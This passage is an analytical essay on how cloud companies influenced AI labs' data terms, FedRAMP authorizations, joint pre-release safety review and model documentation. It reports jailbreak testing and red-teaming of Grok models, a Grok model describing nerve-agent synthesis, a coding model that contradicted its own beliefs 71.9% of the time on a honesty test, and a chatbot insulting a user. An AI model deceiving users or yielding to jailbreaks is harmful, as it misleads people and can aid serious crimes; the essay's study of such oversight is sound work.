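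Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI’s U-Turn* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from a CNBC interview that May: "Customers clearly want us not to train on their data ...". On the day of the change, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's president and chairman, attributed the new terms to customer feedback and to emerging legal challenges around generative AI, according to TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train*. Developers had long complained about the old data policy. Brockman also said that some of the apparent changes were clarifications, since API customers had always owned their inputs and outputs.

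Neither man mentioned Azure. Both had an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that made OpenAI look attentive to its customers, but that explanation also fits what the company was selling that day.

Altman told CNBC in May that OpenAI hadn't trained on API data "for a while". Search Engine Journal took this to mean that the March terms put an existing practice in writing, but he may have meant only the two months since the terms changed. If the practice was older, whatever led OpenAI to stop using the data happened before it made the promise on 1 March. CNBC also reported that OpenAI had updated its terms "quietly", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*. That description is not quite fair, because OpenAI's president had discussed the change with a reporter the day it took effect.

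### What Azure already promised

Azure's terms in 2023 looked very similar. That June, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* reported that Microsoft did not use Azure OpenAI customers' data to improve its products or fine-tune its models. Microsoft stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and its employees could read those that its systems flagged. Customers could apply for an exemption under which Microsoft stored no prompts or outputs.

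| | OpenAI's API, March 2023 | Azure OpenAI, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer opts in | No |
| Storage to detect abuse | 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who may read stored data | OpenAI staff and contractors | Microsoft staff |
| Storing nothing | On request, for low-risk business uses | On approval of an application |

OpenAI may have copied Microsoft, but the dates don't establish that. The 30-day limit and the exemption from storage match closely, and a company inventing its own terms might well have chosen 60 or 90 days. However, the account of Azure dates from June, three months after OpenAI's change. It described Microsoft as repeating its assurances, so they were older than June, though perhaps not older than March. The two companies worked together closely enough that they could have written their terms together, or Microsoft could have borrowed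 from OpenAI.

Anthropic had the same 30-day limit by that July, without selling through Azure. It could have copied either company, or responded to the same demands from the same kind of buyer.

If Azure did make its promise first, Microsoft still wouldn't have needed to demand anything from OpenAI. A bank that disliked OpenAI's data terms could buy the same models from Azure and become Microsoft's customer, so OpenAI would have had to match Azure's terms to compete with its own distributor. This seems the most plausible way for Azure to have influenced the March terms, but it is an inference, and nobody at either company describes it in these interviews and announcements.

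Microsoft also had influence as an investor. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI was under growing pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, and that it reportedly expected only $200 million of revenue in 2023. An investor that wants revenue can push a lab toward business customers, who then ask for promises about their data. In that case, Microsoft would have contributed to those promises without any interest in how long OpenAI kept its logs.

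### Bans and regulators

Companies that barred their staff from using ChatGPT gave OpenAI another reason to act. JPMorgan Chase restricted it in February 2023, early enough to have influenced OpenAI's change in March, and OpenAI was presumably aware that other large companies were worried. Neowin's *OpenAI no longer uses API customer data to train its LLMs* mentioned Samsung's ban on employees using such chatbots over security leaks, but that ban became public only in May, so it can't have caused the change.

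Companies banned ChatGPT mostly to keep employees from pasting company secrets into it. The March terms didn't address this because they didn't cover ChatGPT. If OpenAI had been responding mainly to the bans, it would have made more sense to start with ChatGPT.

European privacy regulators also acted slightly too late to explain the March change. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. On 25 April, while the order was in force, OpenAI let ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) reported. The order is a more plausible explanation for this second change than for the first, although company bans would explain it too. European privacy law had been in force for years by then, so a European customer's lawyers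 could have raised the same concerns with OpenAI well before any regulator did.

Direct customers remain the best-supported cause of the March terms. Altman and Brockman both cited customers as the reason, developers had already complained, and the promise took effect the day OpenAI began selling them a new product. Azure may have supplied the wording, or made the old terms hard to defend by making a competing offer.

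### How a model comes under a cloud's FedRAMP authorization

Federal sales leave better evidence, because the government publishes who holds an authorization and what it covers. AI companies generally need one to sell to federal agencies. But FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* explains that they can also find a cloud provider that already has one. On AWS this works as follows:

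1. AWS runs GovCloud, a set of data-centre regions for government work. It documents its security controls, an outside assessor tests them, and the government authorizes the services inside a defined boundary.
2. Anthropic supplies a model. AWS installs it on Bedrock's servers inside that boundary and operates it there.
3. AWS takes that particular model through approval. It does this for each model separately, so a new version of Claude may reach ordinary customers well before it reaches GovCloud.
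4. An agency opens a GovCloud account and sends prompts to the model. Its security officials rely on the assessment of AWS, and then deal with what remains their own responsibility, such as which employees may log in.

Anthropic's *Claude for government* says that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, that AI models are "software components, not cloud services", and that customers maintain their compliance through the hosting platform.

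Google was first to offer Claude this way. On 2 April 2025, Anthropic announced in *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025) that agencies could use its models at FedRAMP High through Vertex AI, Google's service for running models. An agency sets up Google's Assured Workloads, a tool that enforces the government's restrictions, then picks Claude from Google's catalogue. All Claude models were available, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the most capable.

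AWS followed on 11 June. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), the approval in GovCloud covered FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 on the Defense Department's scale for cloud security. Agencies had a narrower choice there, with only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, though Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 and the Claude 4 models might come later. Agencies could already get the newer model at High from Google, so the difference came from the two clouds' approvals, not Anthropic's own security.

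FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data* reported that Amazon had received authorizations that allowed agencies to use both Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, though Anthropic announced that Claude was "approved". Because Llama's weights are public, Amazon could download the model and run it without inspecting how Meta protects its offices or handles its customers' data. Since Anthropic and Meta got the same result, the approval is poor evidence that either had improved its controls.

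OpenAI's models went through the same process a year later. On 25 June 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced their approval at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, eight weeks after OpenAI's first limited preview on Bedrock. The notice also covered OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

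A lab may still have work to do. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, described one example in FedScoop's *Anthropic eyes FedRAMP accreditation in quest to sell more AI to government*. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, needed Claude in a top-secret cloud to test whether it might reveal sensitive nuclear information. Sellitto called putting it there a "pretty significant engineering effort" that Anthropic led with AWS. The work would have required Anthropic's staff to follow rules that others had written, though making a model run on an isolated network is different from changing how a company controls its employees' access or answers to auditors.

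### Products the labs sell to government themselves

OpenAI's route to FedRAMP shows how much more a lab has to do for a service it runs itself. In November 2024, FedScoop reported that agencies could already reach OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's government cloud, and that OpenAI was seeking Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI (2026) announced that authorization on 27 April 2026, for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API. Getting the Moderate level for its own service took OpenAI at least seventeen months. The High level on Bedrock took eight weeks, but Amazon had spent years preparing the environment that made that possible.

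OpenAI's security and engineering teams had to implement the required security measures, collect evidence that they worked and go through repeated reviews. They also had to maintain separate products. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the federal version of ChatGPT supports only the chat mode, and API customers must send their requests to a designated government address. OpenAI adds features through a process for notifying the government of significant changes. This constrains what OpenAI releases, though only for federal customers, who may lack features that businesses already have.

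In August 2025, the government's FedRAMP program published criteria for prioritizing AI chat services, including separation of customers' data, central control of user accounts and role-based access (FedRAMP, 2025). A vendor also had to show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and be able to meet the requirements within two months of acceptance. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, and OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November. The government set these conditions directly, with no cloud company in between, and OpenAI's work to meet them is described.

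Anthropic has taken a middle course. In 2024 Sellitto told FedScoop that Anthropic wanted to serve governments directly and not always through a partner, but he called FedRAMP "long and complicated" for a company with little experience of government sales. In April 2025, Anthropic instead joined FedStart, a programme that lets companies run their products inside the authorized environment of Palantir, a software company with many defence and intelligence customers. AWS's *Palantir FedStart* listing advertises this as a way to avoid an "onerous and expensive accreditation process". Palantir's main federal cloud service had held High certification since November 2024, according to FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* entry.

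The resulting product is Claude for Government. Agencies use it through a desktop application connected to a dedicated environment inside Palantir's boundary. It has its own administration portal, spending caps and audit log, but it has no web or mobile version and lacks some features of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's standard product for large organizations. Anthropic calls it "our FedRAMP-High offering", but the government's marketplace lists it under Palantir's name because Palantir runs the underlying platform. Palantir originally announced that the arrangement would also meet Impact Level 5, but Anthropic now lists that level as not included.

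Anthropic had to build and maintain a separate product for this, not just supply a model, but it avoided much of the work of getting its own environment authorized. It has no FedRAMP authorization for Claude Enterprise or its own API. It is seeking FedRAMP Moderate for Claude Enterprise and has given no date. Two years after Sellitto said Anthropic wanted to sell directly, an agency that needs FedRAMP authorization still has to get Claude through Google, Amazon or Palantir.

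Selling through other companies seems to have let Anthropic put off this part of its compliance work, which is consistent with the outsourcing answer. But this can't be a general rule, since OpenAI sought its own authorization even though Microsoft's government cloud was available to it. OpenAI wanted to sell agencies ChatGPT Enterprise, its own service, which Microsoft's authorization couldn't cover.

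Other government buyers have approved Anthropic's own systems. In April 2026, Texas certified Claude Enterprise and the Claude API at Level 2 of the state's cloud security programme. *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (Texas Department of Information Resources, 2026) describes both as running in a production environment that an auditor had assessed for SOC 2 Type 2. Here Anthropic's own audit, not a cloud company's, supported a sale to government.

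xAI has started on the longest route. In April 2026, FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reported that the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring its application for a government version of Grok. xAI will have to meet more than 400 security controls and pass an outside assessment. Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, estimates that the process can last a couple of years.

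Agencies didn't wait for xAI to finish its FedRAMP application. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, made Grok available for 42 cents per agency under an 18-month agreement that runs until March 2027. The deal included an option to upgrade to subscriptions "aligned" with FedRAMP, a weaker term than "authorized". Several departments were already using Grok when FedScoop wrote about the application. So even the federal government sometimes buys a product before asking for its certification, and xAI's record would look much the same if it had never appeared on Azure.

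### Why the order does not settle the cause

OpenAI and Anthropic both offered their models through a large cloud before their first known certificates. This order fits the idea that the clouds brought compliance with them, and an OpenAI audit from 2020 would have counted against it. But a fast-growing lab tends to acquire cloud deals, security staff and demanding customers at about the same time. ChatGPT's success at the end of 2022 made businesses want OpenAI's models, which gave Microsoft a reason to promote them and OpenAI's own customers a reason to ask about their data. Microsoft's promotion and the customers' questions could each have happened without causing the other.

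The dates are also imprecise. Only a latest possible date is known for OpenAI's first SOC 2 report, and not even that is known for Anthropic's. Three labs are too few for these uncertainties to average out.

Reasons given at the time are better evidence, and they suggest that customers prompted the March 2023 terms. There is less evidence about SOC 2, ISO 27001 and HIPAA. None of the announcements and policies that give these dates mentions a cloud company requiring a certificate from a lab before selling its models. Cloud companies may have required one privately, since supplier contracts are usually confidential and the labs would have had little reason to publicise it.

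OpenAI's FedRAMP Moderate authorization does not appear to have been preparation for selling through Amazon, despite its timing. OpenAI announced it in April 2026, on the same day that Microsoft's exclusive licence ended and one day before OpenAI's models appeared on Amazon Bedrock. But the authorization covered ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's own API, neither of which Amazon was going to run, and OpenAI had been working toward it since at least November 2024.

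## Microsoft and OpenAI's joint review of models before release

The joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is the most direct case of a cloud company taking part in a lab's safety decisions. Former OpenAI staff and directors have described how it worked, some under oath.

### The process on paper

In a statement dated 26 October 2023, Microsoft (2023) described the review to the British government. In outline, it went like this:

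1. OpenAI developed a model on Azure's supercomputers, working closely with Microsoft.
2. If the model reached a capability threshold that the companies had defined together, they had to review it before its first release or before anyone built it into a product.
3. Staff wrote up how they had looked for risks, measured them and reduced them. Where appropriate, they included evaluations by third parties and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
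4. The DSB reviewed the model with the help of these documents.
5. Microsoft separately reviewed the product that contained the model, to check that its safeguards worked.

Microsoft said the review focused on "AI safety and alignment". It also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what a new model can do, including things its developers didn't plan. Both are part of frontier safety practice, and the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) began in 2021, about two years before labs started publishing frontier safety frameworks.

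The trigger for a review was a little circular, because a model needed one if it was capable enough, but the review was partly meant to find out how capable it was. The companies presumably used early test results to decide whether a model had reached the threshold, which would leave room for disagreement about models near it or new versions of old models.

The method for the documents came partly from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and otherwise from OpenAI's experience. The Standard requires an impact assessment, in which staff work out how a system could cause harm or be misused. It also sets out what Microsoft must tell customers and others about a system's abilities and limits. Microsoft cited the second version, published in June 2022, so the earliest reviews presumably relied on something older.

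Microsoft's example of the separate product review was Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine. Microsoft worked with OpenAI to attack the underlying model, then had a second team attack the chatbot. Staff developed ways to measure jailbreaks, harmful content and answers that the source material didn't support, and repeated the measurements whenever the product changed. They also added content filters, gave the model standing instructions, released the chatbot gradually and limited the length of each conversation. Much of this would also be useful to an ordinary business customer.

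Microsoft also promised that if it trained highly capable models itself, outside experts would test them for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. For OpenAI's models, it referred the British government to OpenAI's own reply.

Microsoft's description of the DSB doesn't give the thresholds or the members' names. It also doesn't cover what happened if the two companies disagreed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's members could stop a Microsoft product or Microsoft's members could stop an OpenAI release.

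### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). *The New York Times* reported on the test in June 2024. Microsoft denied the account to the newspaper and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. According to the same article's summary of Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* article, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

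*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage of the article that refers to "an early version of ChatGPT" instead of GPT-4, which is probably loose wording for the same test. The passage also describes the safety review as required, so the rules don't seem to have left open whether one was needed.

Some of what Indian users saw became public much earlier. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. The user may not have been talking to GPT-4.

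When reporters asked about Sydney in February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told the news site Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Microsoft also tested GPT-4 there in 2022. The statement can still be true, because it describes only how the tests began, but readers would probably have concluded that the Indian tests did not involve OpenAI's newest model.

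Microsoft launched the new Bing that same month. In April, Microsoft (2023) said that it ran on several technologies, including GPT-4. Soon after the launch, users outside India got disturbing replies like those in the Indian complaint, which by then had been on Microsoft's own forum for more than two months. If the companies had reviewed the Indian test properly, they might have found the complaint, though there is no way to know whether that would have changed the launch.

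OpenAI also seems to have had doubts about the wider launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarizes a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. This may or may not be the same warning that *The New Yorker* later connected with India.

The accounts don't explain why Microsoft skipped the review. Search companies constantly test changes on a small share of their users, and a Bing team could have seen the Indian test as another experiment rather than a release. The difference shouldn't have mattered much for the DSB's purposes, since real people were using the model without knowing what it was.

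In its October 2023 statement, Microsoft presented Bing Chat as an example of careful risk management and said that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4. It described the testing before Bing's limited preview but left out the test in India.

### What the directors heard

OpenAI also had an ordinary board of directors, which oversaw the company. Helen Toner was a member until November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

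*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an account by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. In Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports a similar version from Farrow, in which Toner asked for the documentation and found that the most controversial features had not been approved.

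The DSB may have rejected the other two features, or it may not have considered them yet. If it rejected them, it was willing to refuse OpenAI something Altman wanted. If it hadn't considered them, the episode is evidence about Altman's candour, but little evidence of how strict the board was.

Either way, the DSB's records were good enough for Toner, a director, to check what the chief executive had told her. This is close to what we would expect if selling through enterprise clouds had brought in a useful compliance culture, since keeping records that others can inspect is a basic habit of compliance. But Toner had to ask for the records, so it seems nobody routinely sent the DSB's decisions to the directors.

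The directors learned about the Indian test even less formally. As Tasha McCauley, another director, was leaving a meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. According to *The New Yorker*, Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that "it just was kind of completely ignored". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also lists Altman's silence about India among the directors' reasons for distrusting him.

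Toner has described this as part of a pattern. She said in a podcast interview that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for their concerns (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the point about ChatGPT in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quoted her as saying, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things."

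The same deposition contains a rare description of the quality of the safety reviews. According to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner compared making AI models to alchemy because nobody has a clear way to test whether one is safe. She said that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that the process improved, as Microsoft had said it expected, but only somewhat. The earliest reviews, from 2021 and 2022, may have been much rougher than the orderly procedure that Microsoft described to the British government.

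Toner helped remove Altman and has reason to justify that decision, but her account of the DSB is fairly specific, and the approvals were in writing. In his testimony, Altman accused Musk of wanting to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That accusation concerns Musk's reasons for suing and doesn't rebut Toner's claim about the three features.

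### A disputed exemption

In her deposition for the same trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

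TokenFeed, a small news site, adds that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the model went through the DSB anyway. If so, the review happened because a senior executive doubted what she had heard and checked it.

Murati now runs a competing AI company, but Robertson and colleagues reported that she had wanted Altman back after the directors fired him, because she thought OpenAI might fall apart and the directors hadn't followed a process people could trust.

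A chief executive who thought the DSB was irrelevant would hardly need a legal opinion to avoid it. OpenAI's managers evidently treated the review as a requirement and thought an exemption needed a reason. That is a sign of a compliance culture, even if Murati is right that the reason was false.

### Which company did it constrain?

The DSB probably constrained OpenAI more than Microsoft, though unevenly. OpenAI's managers had to seek its approval for GPT-4 features, which it did not approve all at once, and at least one manager insisted on a review when the chief executive said none was needed. The best-documented event on Microsoft's side is a test that went ahead without approval, and Hilton's remark suggests that Microsoft faced few consequences for it.

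This evidence is skewed toward failures, because reporters and lawyers had no reason to look for reviews that went smoothly. Microsoft says the DSB reviewed several frontier models, and some of those reviews may have led to changes that neither company has discussed publicly.

The episodes also fit poorly with the idea that Microsoft taught OpenAI to be careful. In India and before the Bing launch, OpenAI reportedly urged caution and Microsoft went ahead anyway. An OpenAI employee, not Microsoft, called the test a breach. Microsoft did contribute a useful method for documenting risks and a useful second review of the finished product, but the evidence doesn't show that it cared more than OpenAI did about following the joint process. Microsoft was selling its own products built on OpenAI's models, so it had the same commercial reasons to hurry as a lab does.

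Microsoft also had the power to insist on joint review. OpenAI's charter promised that if another project came close to building highly advanced AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted the company's first big deal with Microsoft to preserve that promise. According to *The New Yorker*, he then found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, a contract with a cloud company weakened one of the lab's safety commitments about two years before the joint Deployment Safety Board existed. Altman denied at the time that the provision was there, and now says he doesn't remember the conversation.

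After the 2023 crisis, Microsoft also had an observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while European regulators were examining partnerships between AI companies and their investors. In a letter to OpenAI, Microsoft said that seven months of observing had given it "insights into the board's activities without compromising its independence" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its partners and investors instead.

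OpenAI meanwhile created its own Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety decisions as its models became more capable. The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's processes, and OpenAI adopted its recommendations, including independent governance of safety and security. The DSB may have continued to meet, but a joint board with Microsoft was a more natural arrangement before Microsoft lost its exclusivity in April 2026.

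From what the two companies and their former staff have said, the DSB also lacked an ordinary part of compliance, an outsider who checked whether every model that needed a review had received one. In the cases that became public, an employee spoke up in a corridor, a director asked for documents, or an executive called the general counsel. Auditors preparing SOC 2 reports routinely sample a company's software changes and ask to see the approval for each. An auditor who did the same with a list of the models Microsoft was running for real users in 2022 would have had a good chance of finding the one in India.

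## Did cloud catalogues make labs test and document their models?

The Deployment Safety Board linked one lab to one cloud company. Most developers deal with a cloud through its catalogue, where customers can compare models from many companies and start using one the same day. A catalogue that turned away untested or undocumented models could change how a lab works without any joint board. xAI is the best test of this, because it released its flagship model without publishing any safety tests while trying to get it onto the clouds.

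### Where model cards came from

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to publish a short document with each model, giving its intended uses, how it was tested and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their examples was a system that detects smiles in photographs. Their main worry was unfairness, such as a system making more mistakes on some faces than on others.

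OpenAI wrote a model card for GPT-2 in 2019 and another for GPT-3 in 2020, before Azure offered its models. In 2022 it began using the term "system card" for a document that also covers the filters and other safeguards around a model. Its GPT-4 system card of March 2023 described how outside experts had tested whether the model could help people make dangerous chemicals. Anthropic published its first model card with Claude 2 in July 2023. By then Amazon had announced that Bedrock would include Claude, but had not yet opened the service to all customers.

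Google's cloud division published model cards for two of its own image-recognition services in 2019, and AWS began a similar series for its own services in 2022. But researchers and labs started the practice of documenting frontier models, so cloud providers can at most have spread it to developers who were slower to adopt it.

### What the catalogues ask for

A "model card" in a cloud catalogue may have little to do with safety. xAI's *Community Integrations* guide tells customers who want Grok on Google Cloud to check the model card there for "capabilities, quotas, pricing, and regions". AWS's *Grok 4.6* page gives prices, regions, sample code, a link to the licence and the amount of text the model can take in at once, but no safety results or warnings. Google Cloud assures customers that its own certifications still apply when they use a partner's model, and refers them to the model's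 card or publisher for details about the model.

Microsoft writes much more about the models it sells. For some of those it sells directly, it publishes the results of its own safety evaluations and tells customers which safeguards to use. Its catalogue also has safety benchmarks and a chart for comparing models. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft would rank models' safety using ToxiGen, which tests for veiled hate speech, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. WMDP is closer to frontier safety practice, and xAI also uses it, but it measures what a model knows rather than whether the model would help an attacker.

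Microsoft's entries also have fields for the developer to fill in. Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026) entry contains "The provider has not supplied this information" eight times, including under the model's architecture and the public summary of its training data, but customers could still buy the model. Developers evidently don't have to complete the public entry to get a listing, though Microsoft may ask them for more in private.

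### Grok 4 launches without a card

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Along with its claim of SOC 2 compliance, it said the model would soon reach its "hyperscaler" partners, meaning the largest cloud companies, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*. It published no system card. Earlier versions of Grok had come without published safety tests too, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, so Microsoft must have put Grok 3 in its catalogue that May without a system card from xAI.

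xAI had promised more than this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined other labs in committing to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, told critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Nolan noted that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their system cards were ready, though most leading labs had published some safety information about their most powerful models.

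xAI could therefore tell a bank's security office that it had passed an audit, at a time when it had nothing to show safety researchers. Selling to businesses had given it a reason to get a SOC 2 report but apparently not a reason to publish its safety tests.

The model's safeguards seem to have been poor as well. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post from the AI Lab Watch blog, describes Grok 4 as having "no meaningful safety guardrails" when it came out. Anyone could buy access to it from xAI in that state.

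### Microsoft holds the model back

*Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had pushed to get Grok 3 into the catalogue in time for the company's developer conference in May. Microsoft was preparing to add Grok 4 when, a few days before the model's launch, the Grok chatbot began praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. Warren's sources said the posts alarmed people at Microsoft. Its staff spent July red teaming Grok 4, or attacking it to find weaknesses, and one source called some of the early reports "very ugly". By 7 August Microsoft was planning a private preview for a handful of customers.

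Warren relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft would not comment on the record, but the delay is easy to confirm. Microsoft announced general access to Grok 4 on 29 September, nearly twelve weeks after xAI launched it. Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models on the day they come out. *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*, from Tom's Hardware, also mentions the private preview.

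Microsoft's announcement said it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month to "enhance responsible design", and had put Grok 4 through safety tests and compliance checks. Microsoft switched its content filter on by default and warned customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model". Its catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), was more critical of the model, which Microsoft had found "less aligned" than the others it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. The entry advised customers to use both safety instructions and the content filter, and to run their own tests before relying on the model.

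Microsoft did not treat all of xAI's models this way. Three others were already in the catalogue when Grok 4 arrived, including two versions of Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, puts the model's reasoning close to Grok 4's level. So Microsoft listed a model of similar ability no more than ten days after the card's date. It may have reused what it learned from testing Grok 4, or been less worried about a model that was not in the news.

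The third was Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. In August xAI had published a risk framework under which it would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The AI Lab Watch post notes that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 the following week with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that few people would use it as a general assistant, and that it was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a model meant to read and edit files and run code by itself. Microsoft added the model to its catalogue within about a month, and so did not hold xAI even to xAI's own standard.

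### Did Microsoft get xAI to write a card?

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the model's launch and almost six weeks before its general release on Azure. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, against 22% for human experts, and that it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons to all its products. Buyers and researchers learned a good deal from this that xAI could have told them in July.

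Neither Microsoft nor xAI has said that Microsoft asked for a card, and neither have Warren's sources. Microsoft may still have prompted it, since it had spent July finding problems with the model and was xAI's main route to large businesses. But Microsoft had listed Grok 3 without a card, and the month of joint work it described in September would have begun around the end of August, after the date on the card.

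xAI had other reasons to publish. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* explained, and xAI mentions in the card that its evaluations cover the versions available to customers in the EU. It had also endured a month of public criticism, and its risk framework, which came out together with the card, was already months late. Europe's deadline seems the better explanation for the date, though a company with a dissatisfied distributor would have had one more reason to finish the job.

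xAI could publish a card without anyone outside the company controlling its contents. According to the AI Lab Watch post, the first version credited the UK AI Security Institute with tests of Grok 4's hacking ability. A day or two later, xAI removed the institute's name but kept the conclusion and left the date on the card unchanged. The post's author didn't know why. The ordinary document-control procedures that auditors look for would have recorded the change.

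### Why xAI's results and Microsoft's differ

xAI's numbers in the card look excellent. Its staff wrote a set of requests for help with serious crimes and translated them to make thousands of queries in several languages. They then had another model judge whether Grok 4 had refused. It answered almost none of them, and at most 1% when the testers added a jailbreak. On AgentHarm, a public test in which a model can use tools to carry out malicious tasks, it complied 14% of the time.

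These results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. xAI put its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks there, and reported that this greatly reduced harmful answers. It also filtered incoming requests. But AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 would still describe how to make sarin, a nerve agent, about a week after xAI published the card. It refused a week later. AI Lab Watch suspected that xAI's test questions were unrealistic, perhaps because they all stated a harmful purpose openly, and criticised xAI for relying on safeguards that it hadn't asked anyone to try to break.

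Microsoft runs the model on Azure, so xAI's filters and instructions don't automatically come with it, and customers can write their own instructions. Microsoft may therefore have tested a less protected version of Grok 4 than the one in xAI's card. Neither company has confirmed this, but it would explain part of the gap. It is also consistent with Microsoft's decision to attach its own safety prompt, which customers cannot disable, when it added Grok 4.1 Fast in February 2026, as Moneypenny (2026) announced in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*.

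The two companies also disagree about what counts as harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, without refusing too many sensitive or controversial ones. Microsoft's complaints about the later Grok models include hateful, sexual and violent content, much of it legal. A bank would not want its customer-service assistant to produce such content, but a model that produces it isn't necessarily more likely to help someone start an epidemic. Microsoft's published findings on Grok include nothing specific about biology, where xAI itself considered Grok 4's abilities most worrying.

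The disagreement over jailbreaks is harder to explain as a difference in taste. xAI reported that jailbreaks got Grok 4.20 to answer harmful requests no more than 2% of the time. Microsoft's entry for the next model in the catalogue, *grok-4.3*, refers to a chart showing "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" than for other models. xAI tested Grok 4.20 with its own collection of single-message jailbreaks, and developers can train a model to resist attacks they already know about. Microsoft's testing was useful because a buyer who read only xAI's card would have formed far too favourable an impression.

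### Warnings replace delays

Microsoft's language became harsher over the following months, but the delays got shorter.

| Model | xAI's card | Opened on Azure | Microsoft's published finding | What customers must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 29 September 2025 | "Less aligned" than its other models | Advised to use safety instructions and the content filter |
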